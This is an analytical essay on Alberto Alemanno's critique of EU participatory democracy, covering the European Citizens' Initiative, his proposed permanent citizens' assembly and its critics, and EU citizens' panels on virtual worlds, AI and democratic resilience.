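# Alberto Alemanno on citizen participation in EU technology governance

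## Why Alemanno thinks EU citizens have channels but little influence

Alberto Alemanno is Jean Monnet Professor of European Union Law at HEC Paris, a French business school, and the founder of The Good Lobby, a group that helps citizens and campaigners influence EU policy. Much of his work concerns participatory democracy, in which citizens take part directly in public decisions between elections. His main criticism is that the EU gives citizens many ways to express their views but little influence over decisions. His fullest treatment of participatory democracy is *Towards a permanent citizens' participatory mechanism in the EU* (2022), a study for the European Parliament's constitutional affairs committee. He has since written on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog about the Commission president's undisclosed text messages, vetoes in foreign policy and single laws that amend many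 others.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has a near-monopoly on proposing EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of national ministers, then amend each proposal and adopt or reject it. Citizens elect the Parliament directly, and their national elections decide who sits in the Council, but neither vote determines what the Commission proposes. In *Europe's Democracy Challenge*, Alemanno (2020) complained that more than 200 million people had voted in the 2019 European elections with little direct effect on the next Commission's political direction.

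Besides the vote, the Treaty on European Union gives every citizen "the right to participate in the democratic life of the Union" (Article 10(3)). Article 11 requires the institutions to let citizens and associations make their views known and to maintain a regular dialogue with civil society. The Commission must also consult the parties concerned, and a million citizens may invite the Commission to propose a law. Alemanno reads these articles as making participation a second source of democratic legitimacy, whereas officials had once treated it as a way to collect information. The wording only partly supports this reading. Article 10(1) still founds the Union on representative democracy, as he accepts, and Article 11 requires the institutions to listen without specifying what they must do afterwards.

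### Six channels and three tests

Alemanno assessed six channels for accessibility (who can use the channel, and how easily), responsiveness (what procedural reply a user can expect) and effectiveness (what changes as a result).

| Channel | Who can use it | What should follow | Main weakness, in Alemanno's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for EU documents | In practice, anyone | An answer within 15 working days | Delays, and a cumbersome review after a refusal |
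| Petition to the European Parliament | Any EU resident or organisation, minors included | A parliamentary committee examines admissible petitions | The committee needs the Commission or national authorities to act |
| Commission public consultation | Anyone | Usually a summary of the responses | The Commission chooses when to consult and what to do with the answers |
| Complaint to the European Ombudsman | Any EU citizen, resident or organisation | A reply, and an inquiry into admissible cases of maladministration | The Ombudsman depends on the institution's cooperation |
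| Complaint to the Commission about a member state | Anyone who suspects a breach of EU law | A decision, normally within 12 months, on whether to open a case | The Commission may decline even where it finds a breach |
| European Citizens' Initiative (ECI) | EU citizens, generally of voting age | A reasoned reply once a million people have signed | The Commission may propose nothing |

The usage figures in the 2022 study are small for a Union of about 450 million people. The Commission handled 8,001 requests for documents in 2020. Its consultations drew an average of 2,000 responses in 2017–2018, excluding each year's largest. More than a third of the consultations that EU auditors sampled drew fewer than 75. A 2018 consultation on seasonal clock changes was an exception, with 4.6 million responses, most of them from Germany.

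Although few citizens use these channels, two of them work tolerably well by Alemanno's own numbers. The Commission released documents in full or in part in almost 81% of the 2020 cases, down from 94.6% in 2010, and EU institutions accepted 81% of the Ombudsman's proposals in cases closed in 2020. But a document request only yields information, and an Ombudsman's inquiry only corrects administration. Citizens have less success when they want the Commission to use a power it is free not to use. The Commission warns on its own complaint form that action "is unlikely to directly resolve your personal situation", and people who answer a consultation can seldom tell whether their contribution played any part.

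### The European Citizens' Initiative

The ECI comes closest to giving citizens a role in lawmaking. At least seven citizens from seven member states register a request for new EU action and then have twelve months to collect a million signatures, with a minimum number in each of at least seven countries. National authorities check the signatures. The organisers then meet the Commission and speak at a hearing in Parliament, and within six months the Commission must explain what action it will take, if any.

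Alemanno finds fault with the results of this procedure but not with its responsiveness. By June 2022 the Commission had registered 102 initiatives, of which six had reached a million signatures. Large networks of non-governmental organisations backed all six, which had sponsorship of between €24,000 and €392,000. The other 96 collected an average of about 21,000 signatures each.

He returned to the subject in a June 2025 essay for Verfassungsblog, *When Failure Succeeds and Success Fails*. By then 14 of 119 registered initiatives had passed the threshold, and he argued that none had directly prompted a legislative proposal on its main aim. The essay contrasts two views of the ECI. On the "orthodox" view, which he attributes to the EU institutions, an initiative deserves attention only if it meets every formal requirement, and even then it is an invitation that the Commission may decline.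 Campaigners have gradually moved to a "pragmatic" view, on which registration brings publicity that they can use at any stage of a law's life, however many signatures they collect.

Alemanno therefore argues that, paradoxically, failed initiatives have often achieved more than successful ones. In one of his examples, the Commission added a ban on conversion practices, which try to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity, to its priorities within four months of the initiative's registration, when it had only a few thousand signatures. He also credits One Single Tariff, an initiative in which he took part, with helping to end roaming charges, and Stop TTIP with helping to defeat a trade agreement with the United States. However, the conversion-practices initiative went on to reach a million signatures, so it shows that an ECI can have influence early, not that a failed one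 can. The other two cases, out of more than a hundred failures, are weak support for "often", and the claim about roaming is doubtful because the EU had been capping those charges since 2007, five years before the first ECI.

The Commission disputes the claim that citizens have little influence. Soler (2025), in *With fewer than 10% answered*, quoted a spokesperson who said successful ECIs had triggered the revised Drinking Water Directive, a regulation on transparency in food risk assessment, and the Nature Restoration Law. The European Commission (2026) also refers to "tangible outcomes". Alemanno responds that such laws met secondary aims. The organisers of Right2Water wanted EU law to guarantee water and sanitation for everyone, but the Commission proposed a duty to ensure access for the most vulnerable groups. Whether that counts as success depends on how much of an initiative's demand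 must be met.

He has not always made this distinction so carefully. The 2022 study includes the unqualified statement that none of the six successful initiatives led to concrete policy action, but then lists three as having some actual or possible effect on legislation. According to a list from The Good Lobby (2025), the Commission proposed no new legislation after Right2Water, which his own study contradicts. His narrower claim of June 2025 is the one to rely on.

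Merel Brandt, a lawyer with no evident stake in the campaigns, examined ten successful initiatives in *From Petition to Policy* (2026) and concluded that the ECI secures a right to a hearing and to reasons, but not to legislation. Initiatives gained influence when they matched what the Commission already planned. The conversion-practices case seems to fit this pattern. In other cases, the Commission pointed to the limits of EU powers or put off a decision by ordering further studies. Brandt traces this discretion to the treaty, which gives the Commission alone the right to propose laws. Parliament and the Council can also only request proposals, so a binding ECI would give a million signatories a power that the elected Parliament lacks. This is a fair objection to making initiatives binding, but it does not justify the Commission accepting a request and then letting it lapse.

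This happened with End the Cage Age, an initiative against caging farm animals that gathered about 1.4 million signatures. In June 2021 the Commission promised a proposal by the end of 2023. None came, and the organisers sued. On 25 November 2026 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to set a new timetable. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *European citizens' initiative 'End the Cage Age'* (2026), the duty to give a timetable has no time limit and continues for as long as the Commission still intends to act. The ruling makes delay harder to hide, but it does not compel a proposal, and by its logic a Commission that openly dropped the plan would owe no timetable.

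Some legislation may yet follow. Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after "historic victory"* (2026) reports that the Commission has announced new welfare rules, due by the end of 2026 for chickens kept for eggs or meat and by July 2027 for pigs, but the plan leaves out ducks and rabbits. If those proposals phase out cages, Alemanno will need to amend his claim that no successful initiative has produced a proposal on its main aim. He is also involved in the record he analyses. The Good Lobby's *Court hearing puts EU participatory democracy on trial* (2026) discloses that the group's lawyers represented an intervener on the organisers' side and that it has supported around a dozen ECIs.

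Alemanno expected the pragmatic view to bring record numbers of registrations, but so far it has not. The numbering in the ECI Campaign's *Ongoing ECIs* (2026) had reached 128 by mid-October 2026, perhaps nine more than his count sixteen months earlier. Signatures have grown much faster, from about 10 million in his 2022 study to more than 20 million in Commission figures reported in The Brussels Times' *European Citizens' Initiative turns 15, drives EU law with 20 million voices* (2026). Some of the growth came from technology initiatives. Stop Destroying Videogames collected over 1.29 million valid signatures, and the European Commission (2026) adopted its reply in June 2026.

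### Four obstacles

Alemanno attributes the weak results to four structural causes, the most obvious being that people do not know the channels exist. He estimates that only a few hundred thousand individuals and organisations use any of them each year. In a 2021 survey of young Europeans, 55% said they understood little or nothing about the EU. He blames school curricula and the institutions' web pages, which are technical and get few visitors.

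Fragmentation makes this ignorance worse. The EU added channels over decades without working out how they relate to one another. A complaint to the Ombudsman or the request behind an ECI could also be submitted as a petition, and no one directs newcomers to the right channel. People who use one channel do not see those who use the others, so a fair-sized community of active citizens goes unnoticed, even by its own members.

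Participation is also only weakly connected to decisions. More than a million people signed an ECI to ban the herbicide glyphosate while the EU was deciding whether to renew its approval, yet no procedure linked the two. The Commission replied to the initiative and renewed the approval on the same day, 12 December 2017. Alemanno writes that participation and representation are "like ships that pass in the night". But the same study lists the shorter renewal period among the ECI's effects, so the signatories seem to have had some political weight, even though they had no procedural right to have their views counted in the decision.

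Alemanno considers unequal access the hardest obstacle to remove. The institutions assume that everyone affected by a measure is equally able to respond. In practice, companies dominate consultations, more responses come from northern and western Europe than from the south and east, and few ordinary citizens take part. The Good Lobby (2026) alleges more overt inequality in the handling of Fur Free Europe, an initiative with 1.5 million signatures. It says the Commission held a closed workshop with the fur industry, while the organisers' requests to meet the responsible commissioner went unanswered. The group supported a complaint to the Ombudsman over the matter, so this is one side's account.

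The gap widens as the subject becomes more technical. The Commission usually consults through a questionnaire in specialist language, often available only in English, French and German. Answering it well takes expertise and staff time, which cost money. The officials who read the answers want technical input and, according to Alemanno, tend to discount submissions from citizens and public-interest groups as value judgements. A company can answer the questions by calculating what a requirement would cost, but someone who objects to the measure's purpose may find no question that lets them say so. Those with the least money to spend then stop taking part because the Commission gives them poor feedback, so the next consultation draws an even narrower range of respondents.

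Alemanno makes this argument about consultations in general. Applying it to digital and AI law is an inference, but an easy one, because developers hold much of the information about how their systems behave, and a question about testing thresholds can conceal a choice about how much risk the public should bear. The study documents who responds to consultations but does not trace how the responses affect the text of laws, and companies can dominate a consultation without getting the outcome they want.

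### Why controversy did not bring democracy

A single portal and better translation would ease some of these problems, and Alemanno favours both. He doubts that repairs to the channels would suffice. Alemanno (2024), in *Citizen participation in the EU's democratic life*, argued that the channels stand apart from the places where citizens form their political opinions and will, which are national. Alemanno, in *Democratisation through Europeanisation*, builds that remark into an explanation:

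1. At first Europeans accepted integration while knowing little about it and caring less.
2. Theorists of integration expected this to change. As the EU did more, its decisions would enter national debate and cause controversy, people would pay attention, and their attention would bring both further integration and democratic control.
3. The controversy came, and so did further integration.
4. Democratic control did not follow.
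5. It failed to follow because the controversy stayed inside each member state.

The euro crisis is an easy illustration, though not one he uses here. Germans argued over what their government should pay and Greeks over what theirs should accept, and no election put the same choice to both. Alemanno's name for the missing development is Europeanisation, by which he means EU politics becoming a political space that crosses national borders, so that disputes divide and unite people across them. He would judge a proposed reform by whether it can:

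- generate political exchange about EU issues across borders, among citizens and among their representatives;
- bring out knowledge and insights that would not arise in a national setting;
- connect national elections, which decide who sits in the Council, with European elections, and show voters that the same political actors inhabit both;
- create some democratic legitimation at the transnational level, for instance by letting citizens set the agenda or respond to pending proposals.

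He believes a permanent assembly of randomly selected citizens could do all this. He concedes that national leaders have reason to resist it, since they stand to lose power at home and in Brussels, but he hopes shocks such as the war in Ukraine and the EU's eastward enlargement will help bring it about.

Some steps in Alemanno's explanation are better supported than others. The early indifference and the later controversy are empirical claims, and he cites political scientists who have studied them. The theorists' predictions are on record. His claim that democratic control did not follow depends partly on what counts as democratic control. The Lisbon Treaty strengthened Parliament and created the ECI, and someone who counts those changes as democratisation will think the prediction was half right. The most important step is the causal claim that controversy failed to democratise the EU because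 it stayed national. Alemanno mainly cites his own earlier work for this, and he does not compare disputes that crossed borders with disputes that stayed at home. He also writes that politicisation played out "exclusively" within national boundaries, which is hard to reconcile with his own account of Stop TTIP, a campaign across several countries that he thinks helped to defeat a trade agreement.

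The ECI raises a further difficulty for him. It requires organisers to win support in at least seven countries and gives them a formal way to set the EU's agenda, so it partly meets his first and last criteria. Yet by his own account it has produced very little, because the Commission can decline to act. Cross-border politics may be necessary for citizens to gain influence, but the ECI's record suggests that it would leave the Commission's discretion unchanged.

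## From the Conference on the Future of Europe to a permanent citizens' assembly

The Commission's freedom to decline is also the main problem for Alemanno's own remedy, a permanent citizens' assembly. In a citizens' assembly, randomly selected people learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. His proposal grew out of the Conference on the Future of Europe, which the Parliament, the Council and the Commission ran jointly from May 2021 to May 2022.

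### How the Conference worked

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, suggested a Conference on the Future of Europe in 2019. Ursula von der Leyen took up the idea when national leaders nominated her as Commission president, although she had not stood in that year's European elections. The Conference had three levels. Anyone could post ideas on a multilingual website. Four European Citizens' Panels, each with 200 randomly selected members, then discussed the topics and made recommendations. Finally, a plenary of about 450 people turned the recommendations into proposals to the three institutions.

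Recruiters found the 800 panel members by telephone, and about a quarter were under 25. A recommendation needed the support of 70% of a panel. Matlak's interview with Alemanno in *Future of Europe* took place in December 2021, just after the panel on democracy and the rule of law had adopted 39 of its 42 recommendations. A recommendation about including minorities in policymaking narrowly failed, which Alemanno blamed on the small number of minority members in the room.

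Alemanno counts 108 citizens' representatives in the plenary, 80 of them from the European panels, alongside 108 members of the European Parliament, 108 national parliamentarians and 54 government representatives. The other members came from the Commission, regional and local authorities, business, trade unions and civil society. The final text required consensus among the EU institutions and national parliaments, but not the citizens' agreement. If the plenary departed substantially from the panels' recommendations, it had to say so. The plenary finished with 49 proposals in May 2022, one of which called for regular citizens' assemblies with a basis in binding EU law.

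### From critic to defender

Alemanno at first dismissed the Conference as a top-down attempt to lend legitimacy to a Commission president whom voters had not chosen. He explained his change of mind in *The Conference on the Future of Europe is the first exercise*, an interview with Missions Publiques, which helped run the panels. Quarrels over the mandate and then the pandemic had delayed the start by a year, and officials used the time to learn from people who organise citizens' assemblies. The new design brought together randomly selected people from different countries and had them meet with elected politicians. He concluded that the institutions no longer fully controlled the exercise.

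In *A Citizens' Assembly for Europe*, Kalypso Nicolaidis, a scholar of European integration, recalls that she, Alemanno and the campaigner Niccolò Milanese had already called in 2020 for the Conference to create a permanent assembly. She and Alemanno also attended the Florence session of the democracy panel as expert observers. In *Citizen Power Europe*, Alemanno and Nicolaidis (2021) called the panel's energy "contagious and inspiring" and admitted their bias. They also wrote that the panel had too many topics and too little time, that it seldom confronted hard trade-offs, and that people who like the EU may have been readier to accept the invitation.

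When the Conference ended, Alemanno drew four lessons from it in *What have we learned from the Conference on the Future of Europe?* The first was that citizens, rather than governments or EU institutions, had demanded reform this time, so politicians would have to account for how they followed it up. The second was that deliberation by randomly selected people can work across borders. The third was that the EU can trust popular judgement, which it had regarded with suspicion since its post-war beginnings. The fourth was that a mixed plenary can connect participation with representation, because elected members and members chosen by lot have to answer each other's arguments.

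The lesson about deliberation has the best support, though he had told Matlak that the discussions were probably less intensive than those of national assemblies in Ireland and France. His claim that the Conference unlocked contentious issues goes too far. He compares it with Ireland, where citizens deliberated before same-sex marriage and abortion were legalised, but the whole Irish electorate then decided both questions in referendums. No referendum followed the Conference, and by his own account twelve governments were soon publicly resisting treaty change.

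Critics also noticed that the recommendations were strongly pro-European. Alemanno attributes this to the experience of talking with other Europeans rather than to biased selection. He may be right, but he did not know then how many people had declined the invitation. Without that figure, or a comparison of members' opinions before and after the discussions, nobody can separate the two explanations.

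### The Citizens' Chamber and its panels

Of the 289 citizens' assemblies that the OECD had mapped by 2020, only 14 belonged to a lasting arrangement. In his September 2022 study for the Parliament, Alemanno proposed an arrangement that would outlast any one Commission. He split the work between two bodies because randomly selected bodies seem to work best when their task is narrow. A permanent Citizens' Chamber would propose topics and monitor follow-up, while a temporary thematic panel would deliberate on a single subject. The German-speaking region of Belgium already divides the work in a similar way.

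The cycle would run as follows:

1. Ideas enter a public register. Citizens supply them through petitions, ECIs and the other existing channels. Parliament, the Council and the European Council, where heads of state and government meet, supply others through their reports, requests and conclusions.
2. The Chamber ranks the topics and proposes one or more thematic panels each year.
3. The Commission, the Council and Parliament jointly decide to convene a panel, and in doing so commit themselves to following up its work.
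4. The panel deliberates, approves a report and presents its recommendations to the three institutions.
5. Each institution responds separately, within its own powers.
6. The three agree on a common reply and announce it with the State of the Union address, which the Commission president gives in Parliament every September.
7. The Chamber monitors what the institutions do. It can propose recalling the panel while the Commission is drafting a law or while Parliament and the Council are negotiating one.

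Chamber members would serve for two years. An advisory body such as the European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and other groups, would host their secretariat. Politicians would not sit in the chamber or the panels, although months earlier Alemanno had praised the Conference's plenary, which mixed politicians with citizens. He now warned that elected members can bring party loyalties and hierarchy into the discussion, and he allowed them to join citizens only if a panel is recalled during lawmaking.

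Alemanno argues that the EU could set all this up without changing its treaties. Article 295 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the three institutions make agreements, which can be binding, about how they cooperate. They could use such an interinstitutional agreement to establish the Chamber and promise to answer the panels. The Chamber and the panels would only advise, because the treaties determine who makes EU law and an agreement of this kind cannot change that. Their members also lack a mandate from voters, which is a democratic reason for the same limit.

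Alemanno finds support in *Efler v Commission*, a 2017 judgment about the Stop TTIP European Citizens' Initiative (ECI). The Commission had argued that letting citizens ask it to abandon trade negotiations would upset the balance between the institutions. The EU's General Court disagreed, because the Commission remained free to refuse. On that reasoning, Alemanno's assembly would be lawful as long as the Commission could refuse its recommendations. But the Commission's freedom to refuse is also why the ECI has achieved so little, so the assembly would have the same weakness.

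### A petition on AI in hiring

In a hypothetical example (not Alemanno's), a rejected job applicant petitions Parliament in January 2027 for a right to human review whenever software screens out an application. Parliament's petitions committee accepts the petition and it enters the register, where it competes with every other topic, including some that heads of government have endorsed. Because Alemanno gives the Chamber no criteria for ranking topics, it could easily pass over one person's petition.

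Suppose the Chamber ranks AI in hiring first and proposes a panel on it. The three institutions must then agree to convene the panel. The process could end there if the Commission objects that the EU's AI Act already regulates recruitment software, or if national ministers object that hiring is a matter for their own labour law.

If all three agree, they convene the panel in September 2027 and it meets over the winter. Alemanno wants the institutions to convene new panels, receive recommendations and report on earlier recommendations on the same day each year. The panel would therefore present its recommendations in September 2028, and the institutions would give their common reply in September 2029. That reply might contain only what the least willing institution could accept. Even if the reply were favourable, the Commission would still have to draft a law, and Parliament and the Council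 could remove the right to human review from it.

So the yearly cycle would take more than two and a half years to produce an answer, and by then the Chamber members who chose the topic would probably have left. Their successors could publicise a delay and ask for the panel to meet again, but could not force anyone to act.

### Who gets in, and who can say no

Alemanno would draw the Chamber only from people who have already sat in a local, national or European citizens' assembly, because the two-year term is short and he wants members to arrive with experience. This would make the pool small and unrepresentative. People in countries that have held few assemblies would seldom qualify, and every member would have accepted such an invitation at least twice. Balancing the Chamber by gender, age, education and residence would not remove this bias, since people who accept may care more about politics,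 or think better of the EU, than people of the same age and education who decline. The bias would also matter more in the Chamber than in a panel, because the Chamber influences what every panel discusses. Drawing members from the whole population and training them would be fairer.

Alemanno foresees that the institutions might refuse to convene a panel. One of his suggestions is to make the decision almost automatic in some cases, such as when an ECI gathers 100,000 signatures in the first three months of the cycle. Few initiatives would qualify, because most never collect that many, and the rule would not help the job applicant's petition.

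The institutions could well refuse. In *Participatory democracy at the EU level* (2024), Janis Emmanouilidis and Corina Stratulat of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, write that national governments worry about losing more power to Brussels and that some Commission officials worry about their monopoly on proposing laws. They add that others in the EU suspect the Commission of using citizens to promote its own plans. A joint decision would require all of them to set these fears aside at once.

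Alemanno also co-wrote a more detailed model with Abels and other colleagues, *Next level citizen participation in the EU* (2022), for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. They proposed a Citizens' Board of 54 members, two from each member state, and assemblies of 204. Anyone could suggest a topic through an annual open call, without collecting signatures. Recommendations would need consensus or 75% support. Each institution would have six months to respond, and a joint action plan would follow within twelve. The deadlines are an improvement, as is the rule that only half of the Board changes each year. But Board members would still need previous experience, the institutions would still have to approve each assembly, and the Commission would host the secretariat that filters the topics. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that raising expectations and then rejecting the results could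 damage the legitimacy the assembly was meant to provide.

### Objections to a permanent assembly

*Should a Citizens' Assembly Complement the European Parliament?* (Bauböck and Nicolaidis, 2025) collects responses to Nicolaidis's more ambitious plan for an assembly that would travel around Europe and share power with Parliament. The critics were responding to that plan, so their arguments apply only partly to Alemanno's advisory model.

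The political theorists Cristina Lafont and Nadia Urbinati ask what happens when the assembly and Parliament disagree. If Parliament prevails, the assembly is only advisory and politicians can ignore it. If the assembly prevails, a few unelected people whom voters cannot remove overrule everyone else's representatives. Lafont and Urbinati also expect the public to take no interest, because it has nothing to do.

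Alemanno's 2022 model lets politicians ignore the assembly, so it could not overrule Parliament. He and Nicolaidis also answered the charge of rivalry by writing that usurpation was not an immediate risk in the EU, which lacks the generally accepted representative system that democratic states have. This is unconvincing, since voters elect the European Parliament directly and a competitor threatens a weak parliament more than a strong one. In his chapter in Bauböck and Nicolaidis, Alemanno instead sets institutional design aside and argues that an assembly would help to Europeanise politics, whatever its exact powers and without devaluing Parliament.

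Alemanno has no full reply to the point about public indifference. Two hundred people from different countries can debate in one room, but their debate will spread only if journalists and parties take it up. He told Matlak that no Brussels correspondent had travelled to Florence for what was probably the most important panel so far. He wants an assembly partly because Europe has no common public sphere, but the assembly would need something like one to have the effect he hopes for.

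Lafont and Urbinati's alternative is closer to his model than one might expect from the dispute. They would have many assemblies across Europe review initiatives that civil society groups submit with a modest number of signatures. The assemblies would then send the initiatives to public authorities, which would have to discuss them, or, where appropriate, to a referendum. Alemanno's register already collects citizens' petitions and initiatives. Requiring Parliament to debate each panel's report would meet part of their objection, probably without treaty change.

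Chiara Valsangiacomo and Christina Zuber, also writing in Bauböck and Nicolaidis, share the objection to sortition (choosing members by lottery) but want citizens to have real legislative power. They propose liquid democracy, which, unlike Alemanno's proposal, would give everyone a part to play. Every EU citizen or resident would have an online account and could either vote personally or give the vote to a proxy, who could pass it on. A nurse might vote on health policy herself and let an economist she trusts vote on trade, and she could take that vote back at any time.

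His chapter does not discuss the idea, but his work on unequal access suggests that a system that depends on people logging in would probably favour the well-informed and well-organised groups that already dominate EU consultations, whereas a lottery can select people who would never volunteer. Valsangiacomo and Zuber acknowledge that experiments with liquid democracy have so far been confined to political parties. Alemanno's legal reasoning implies that an assembly with legislative power would also need treaty change.

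The European Policy Centre supports more participation but opposes reducing it to one permanent mechanism. Emmanouilidis and Stratulat prefer several instruments for different purposes:

- a forum of citizens and elected politicians, every five years, on the EU's priorities;
- local, regional, national and European panels on major transformations;
- a citizens' panel to accompany reform of the EU's institutions;
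- a forum on enlargement that includes people from countries hoping to join.

They argue that this variety would suit different occasions and involve more people.

A Chamber that can propose panels on any subject partly addresses this. For the rest, Alemanno relies on the value of permanence. He and Nicolaidis argue that politicians who decide case by case whether to consult citizens will do so when it suits them. Nicolaidis adds that a standing body could have its own budget and learn from one round to the next. These arguments would be stronger if the Chamber could convene a panel itself. Under the 2022 model, permanence would make a refusal to convene one more visible but would not prevent it. Alemanno and Nicolaidis also left open whether permanent assemblies would enliven participation or sterilise it, and the Conference cannot settle that question because it ran only once.

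### The Democratic Odyssey

Nicolaidis and her partners launched the Democratic Odyssey project after the 2020 appeal, as a proof of concept for a permanent assembly. European Alternatives, a campaign group that backs the idea, gives the main results in its announcement *Democracy in Crisis* (2025). In 2024–2025 some 300 citizens met in Athens, Florence, Vienna and online to discuss how Europe could manage crises more democratically. The discussions led to a charter with ten "democratic pathways" and a call for a permanent assembly as a new European chamber. The organisers arranged a debate on the proposal at the European Parliament for 14 October 2025.

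The project is good evidence that a cross-border assembly can move between cities without the Commission running it. The call for a permanent assembly is weaker evidence, because the organisers had set out to promote one. Academics and campaigners convened the citizens themselves, so the project could not test whether the Commission, the Council and Parliament would agree to convene a panel.

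## What citizens' panels on digital technology and AI have done

EU institutions have asked randomly selected citizens about technology several times, beginning with the Conference. One of its four panels covered digital transformation along with the economy, jobs and education. Among other things, its members wanted EU data protection law enforced more strictly against the largest data companies, including those based outside Europe. Five of the Conference's 49 final proposals dealt with digital matters, though none was mainly about AI. They covered access to infrastructure, digital skills, cybersecurity and disinformation, data protection, and innovation in business.

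The effect of the Conference's panels is hard to determine. Missions Publiques' *European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience* counts 178 recommendations from the panels and more than 300 "related actions", but an action can be related to a recommendation without resulting from it. The Commission proposed the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, in December 2020 and the AI Act in April 2021, before the Conference opened. The panels therefore prompted neither law, though they could in principle have influenced the negotiations that followed.

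The Conference's clearest legacy is the format. The Commission has run its own European Citizens' Panels since December 2022, and the European Commission's *Share your views and help shape EU policies* counts nine of them, with 1,300 participants. Only one had a technology as its subject, but others came to technology by another route. The 2024 panel on hatred in society wanted AI to curb hate speech on social networks and a duty on platforms to show a broader range of opinions, according to Missions Publiques' *What conclusions for the European Citizens' Panel on combating hatred?*

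### Virtual worlds, 2023

Between February and April 2023, the Commission brought together 150 citizens from across the EU to discuss virtual worlds, the computer-generated spaces also known as the metaverse. They met for two weekends in Brussels and one online. For the online weekend, the organisers commissioned a virtual world where each participant steered an avatar, but most of the discussion took place over ordinary video calls.

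The most detailed account is Petit and Oleart's *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026), published in Politics and Governance. The Commission asked the participants what principles and actions should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds". Organisers told them that the topic had come out of the Conference. According to Petit and Oleart, however, the Commission picked topics from policy files already under way in departments willing to take part, and Missions Publiques had lobbied for a panel on technology before it helped to run this one.

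The panel produced 23 recommendations. In one, it asked companies, researchers and EU institutions to work together so that virtual worlds develop in line with EU values. In another, it favoured rewarding companies that comply over penalising those that do not. Only one recommendation mentioned binding legislation, and more than a quarter concerned research, innovation, development and the labour market.

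In July 2023 the Commission published a strategy on virtual worlds that acknowledged the panel but kept the citizens' input largely separate. Elsewhere the strategy cited their recommendations on specific points or where they supported its own arguments. These references do not show that the panel changed a decision. The Commission held an online feedback event for the participants in February 2024. By then Parliament had adopted a resolution on virtual worlds, mostly about the internal market and consumer protection.

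### AI in Belgium, 2024

While Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council in the first half of 2024, its foreign ministry convened a panel on AI with help from Missions Publiques and two other firms. Sixty people met in Brussels for three weekends between February and April. Democracy Technologies, a publication about tools for public participation, called it the EU's first citizens' assembly on AI, though every member was Belgian.

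The organisers invited 16,200 people, and just over 1,000 registered an interest. From these they chose 60 to match the population, except that they reserved a third of the places for people aged 16 to 24. Democracy Technologies considers the response high for a lottery. Still, about 94% of those invited did not register, and their views on AI may have differed from those of the people who did.

The organisers asked how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brings, and what European politicians and companies should concentrate on over the next five years. Within those limits, the participants chose their own themes, including health, defence, work and education. They produced nine key messages, each containing a "vision" rather than a precise recommendation. On the economy, they mostly called for incentives for private investment, low taxes and partnerships between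 government and business. They also wanted the EU to lead in research and in setting international rules for AI.

The panel came too late to influence the content of the AI Act, which the EU institutions had agreed on in December 2023. The organisers aimed instead to inspire the EU's strategic agenda for 2024–2029, which national leaders adopted two months after the last session. Maarten Demarsin, one of the organisers, told Democracy Technologies that it would be an "amazing success" if the agenda took account of the findings or if a later presidency held its own assembly. A ministry representative promised to pass the panel's work on to politicians.

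Petit and Oleart do not trace any policy decision to the panel, and they suspect that nobody meant it to have a concrete policy purpose. They base this suspicion on the organisers' description of the panel as a "message to society, not just political players". This is weak evidence, because "not just" means that the message was also for politicians. A better reason for the suspicion is that nobody committed to reply.

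### Democratic resilience, 2026

The Commission's latest panel ended on 22 November 2026. About 150 citizens from all 27 member states met in Brussels in September, online in October and in Brussels again in November. Missions Publiques and its German partner Ifok designed and ran the sessions. The participants considered how to make democracy stronger and more resilient, and what the EU should do so that everyone can take part in it. On the second question, they were told to build on the European Democracy Shield, a strategy the Commission had presented a year earlier.

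The European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience* lists AI, safe social media platforms and "technological sovereignty" (roughly, Europe's ability to rely on its own technology) among the panel's main topics. The panel again adopted 23 recommendations. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* (2026) describes four groups of them. The group on information and technology calls for reliable information, safer online spaces and better media literacy.

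It is too early to look for the recommendations' effects. Under the timeline in the European Commission's *Online debate on Democratic Resilience*, the Commission will act on them from November 2026 and tell citizens in 2027 which policies they informed. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president who received the recommendations, said they "reinforce our commitment" to democratic trust and safer online spaces. A recommendation that conflicts with the Commission's existing plans will be a harder test of its willingness to act.

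### Who shapes the answers

Petit and Oleart attended all three weekends of both the virtual worlds panel and the Belgian one. They took field notes, interviewed organisers and spoke with participants and facilitators. They also sorted the recommendations by theme and catalogued the experts by employer. In Belgium they could follow only the French-speaking working groups, but much of the programme took place in plenary sessions with interpretation. They conclude that both panels were "citizenwashing", meaning that the organisers made the public appear involved while steering participants towards existing policy, which large technology companies had helped to shape.

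The steering began with the two questions, which both presupposed that the technology would develop and so excluded whether the EU should invest in virtual worlds at all. The first benefit mentioned in the briefing on virtual worlds was trying on clothes while shopping online. Participants learned little about who owns the technology, how much energy it uses or where its parts come from.

On the virtual worlds panel, Commission staff provided the most expert input, followed by academics, then company representatives and IT consultants. An executive from the carmaker Renault spoke, and the organisers played the company's three-minute promotional film without offering a critical view. At the end of the first weekend, experts answered the participants' questions alongside an improvised comedy act. On the second day of the last session, one participant was still asking what the metaverse was.

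The Belgian organisers provided no briefing at the start. They circulated a list of books, films and television series that included a book by Microsoft's president, another by the head of Microsoft AI, and the dystopian series *Black Mirror*. More than 40 experts took part, but none came from the trade unions and digital rights groups that were then criticising the AI Act as too weak. When a participant asked why a discussion of AI in warfare kept returning to Ukraine and left out Israel's use of it against Palestinians, a moderator cut the question short. An expert later addressed the point briefly.

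The most damaging finding is that the organisers changed the choice of experts for the last Belgian session to "re-balance" the discussion, because they thought participants had become too critical of AI. Organisers may reasonably correct a one-sided briefing, but Petit and Oleart report that no expert had directly attacked AI. The organisers were therefore responding to the citizens' opinions, which the panel was set up to find out.

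There is good evidence that organisers narrowed the debate, but much weaker evidence that they did so to the advantage of large technology companies. Petit and Oleart infer this advantage from two resemblances, one between the panels' results and EU policy, the other between EU policy and what the industry had lobbied for. They did not survey participants before and after the panels, and they had no comparison group with different experts, so nobody can tell how far the briefing changed opinions. Some of the panels' themes also fit poorly with the claim. Participants and organisers spoke of making Europe less dependent on foreign companies such as Meta, and the panel on hatred, part of the same Commission series, wanted to force platforms to change their algorithms.

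### Lotteries and organisations

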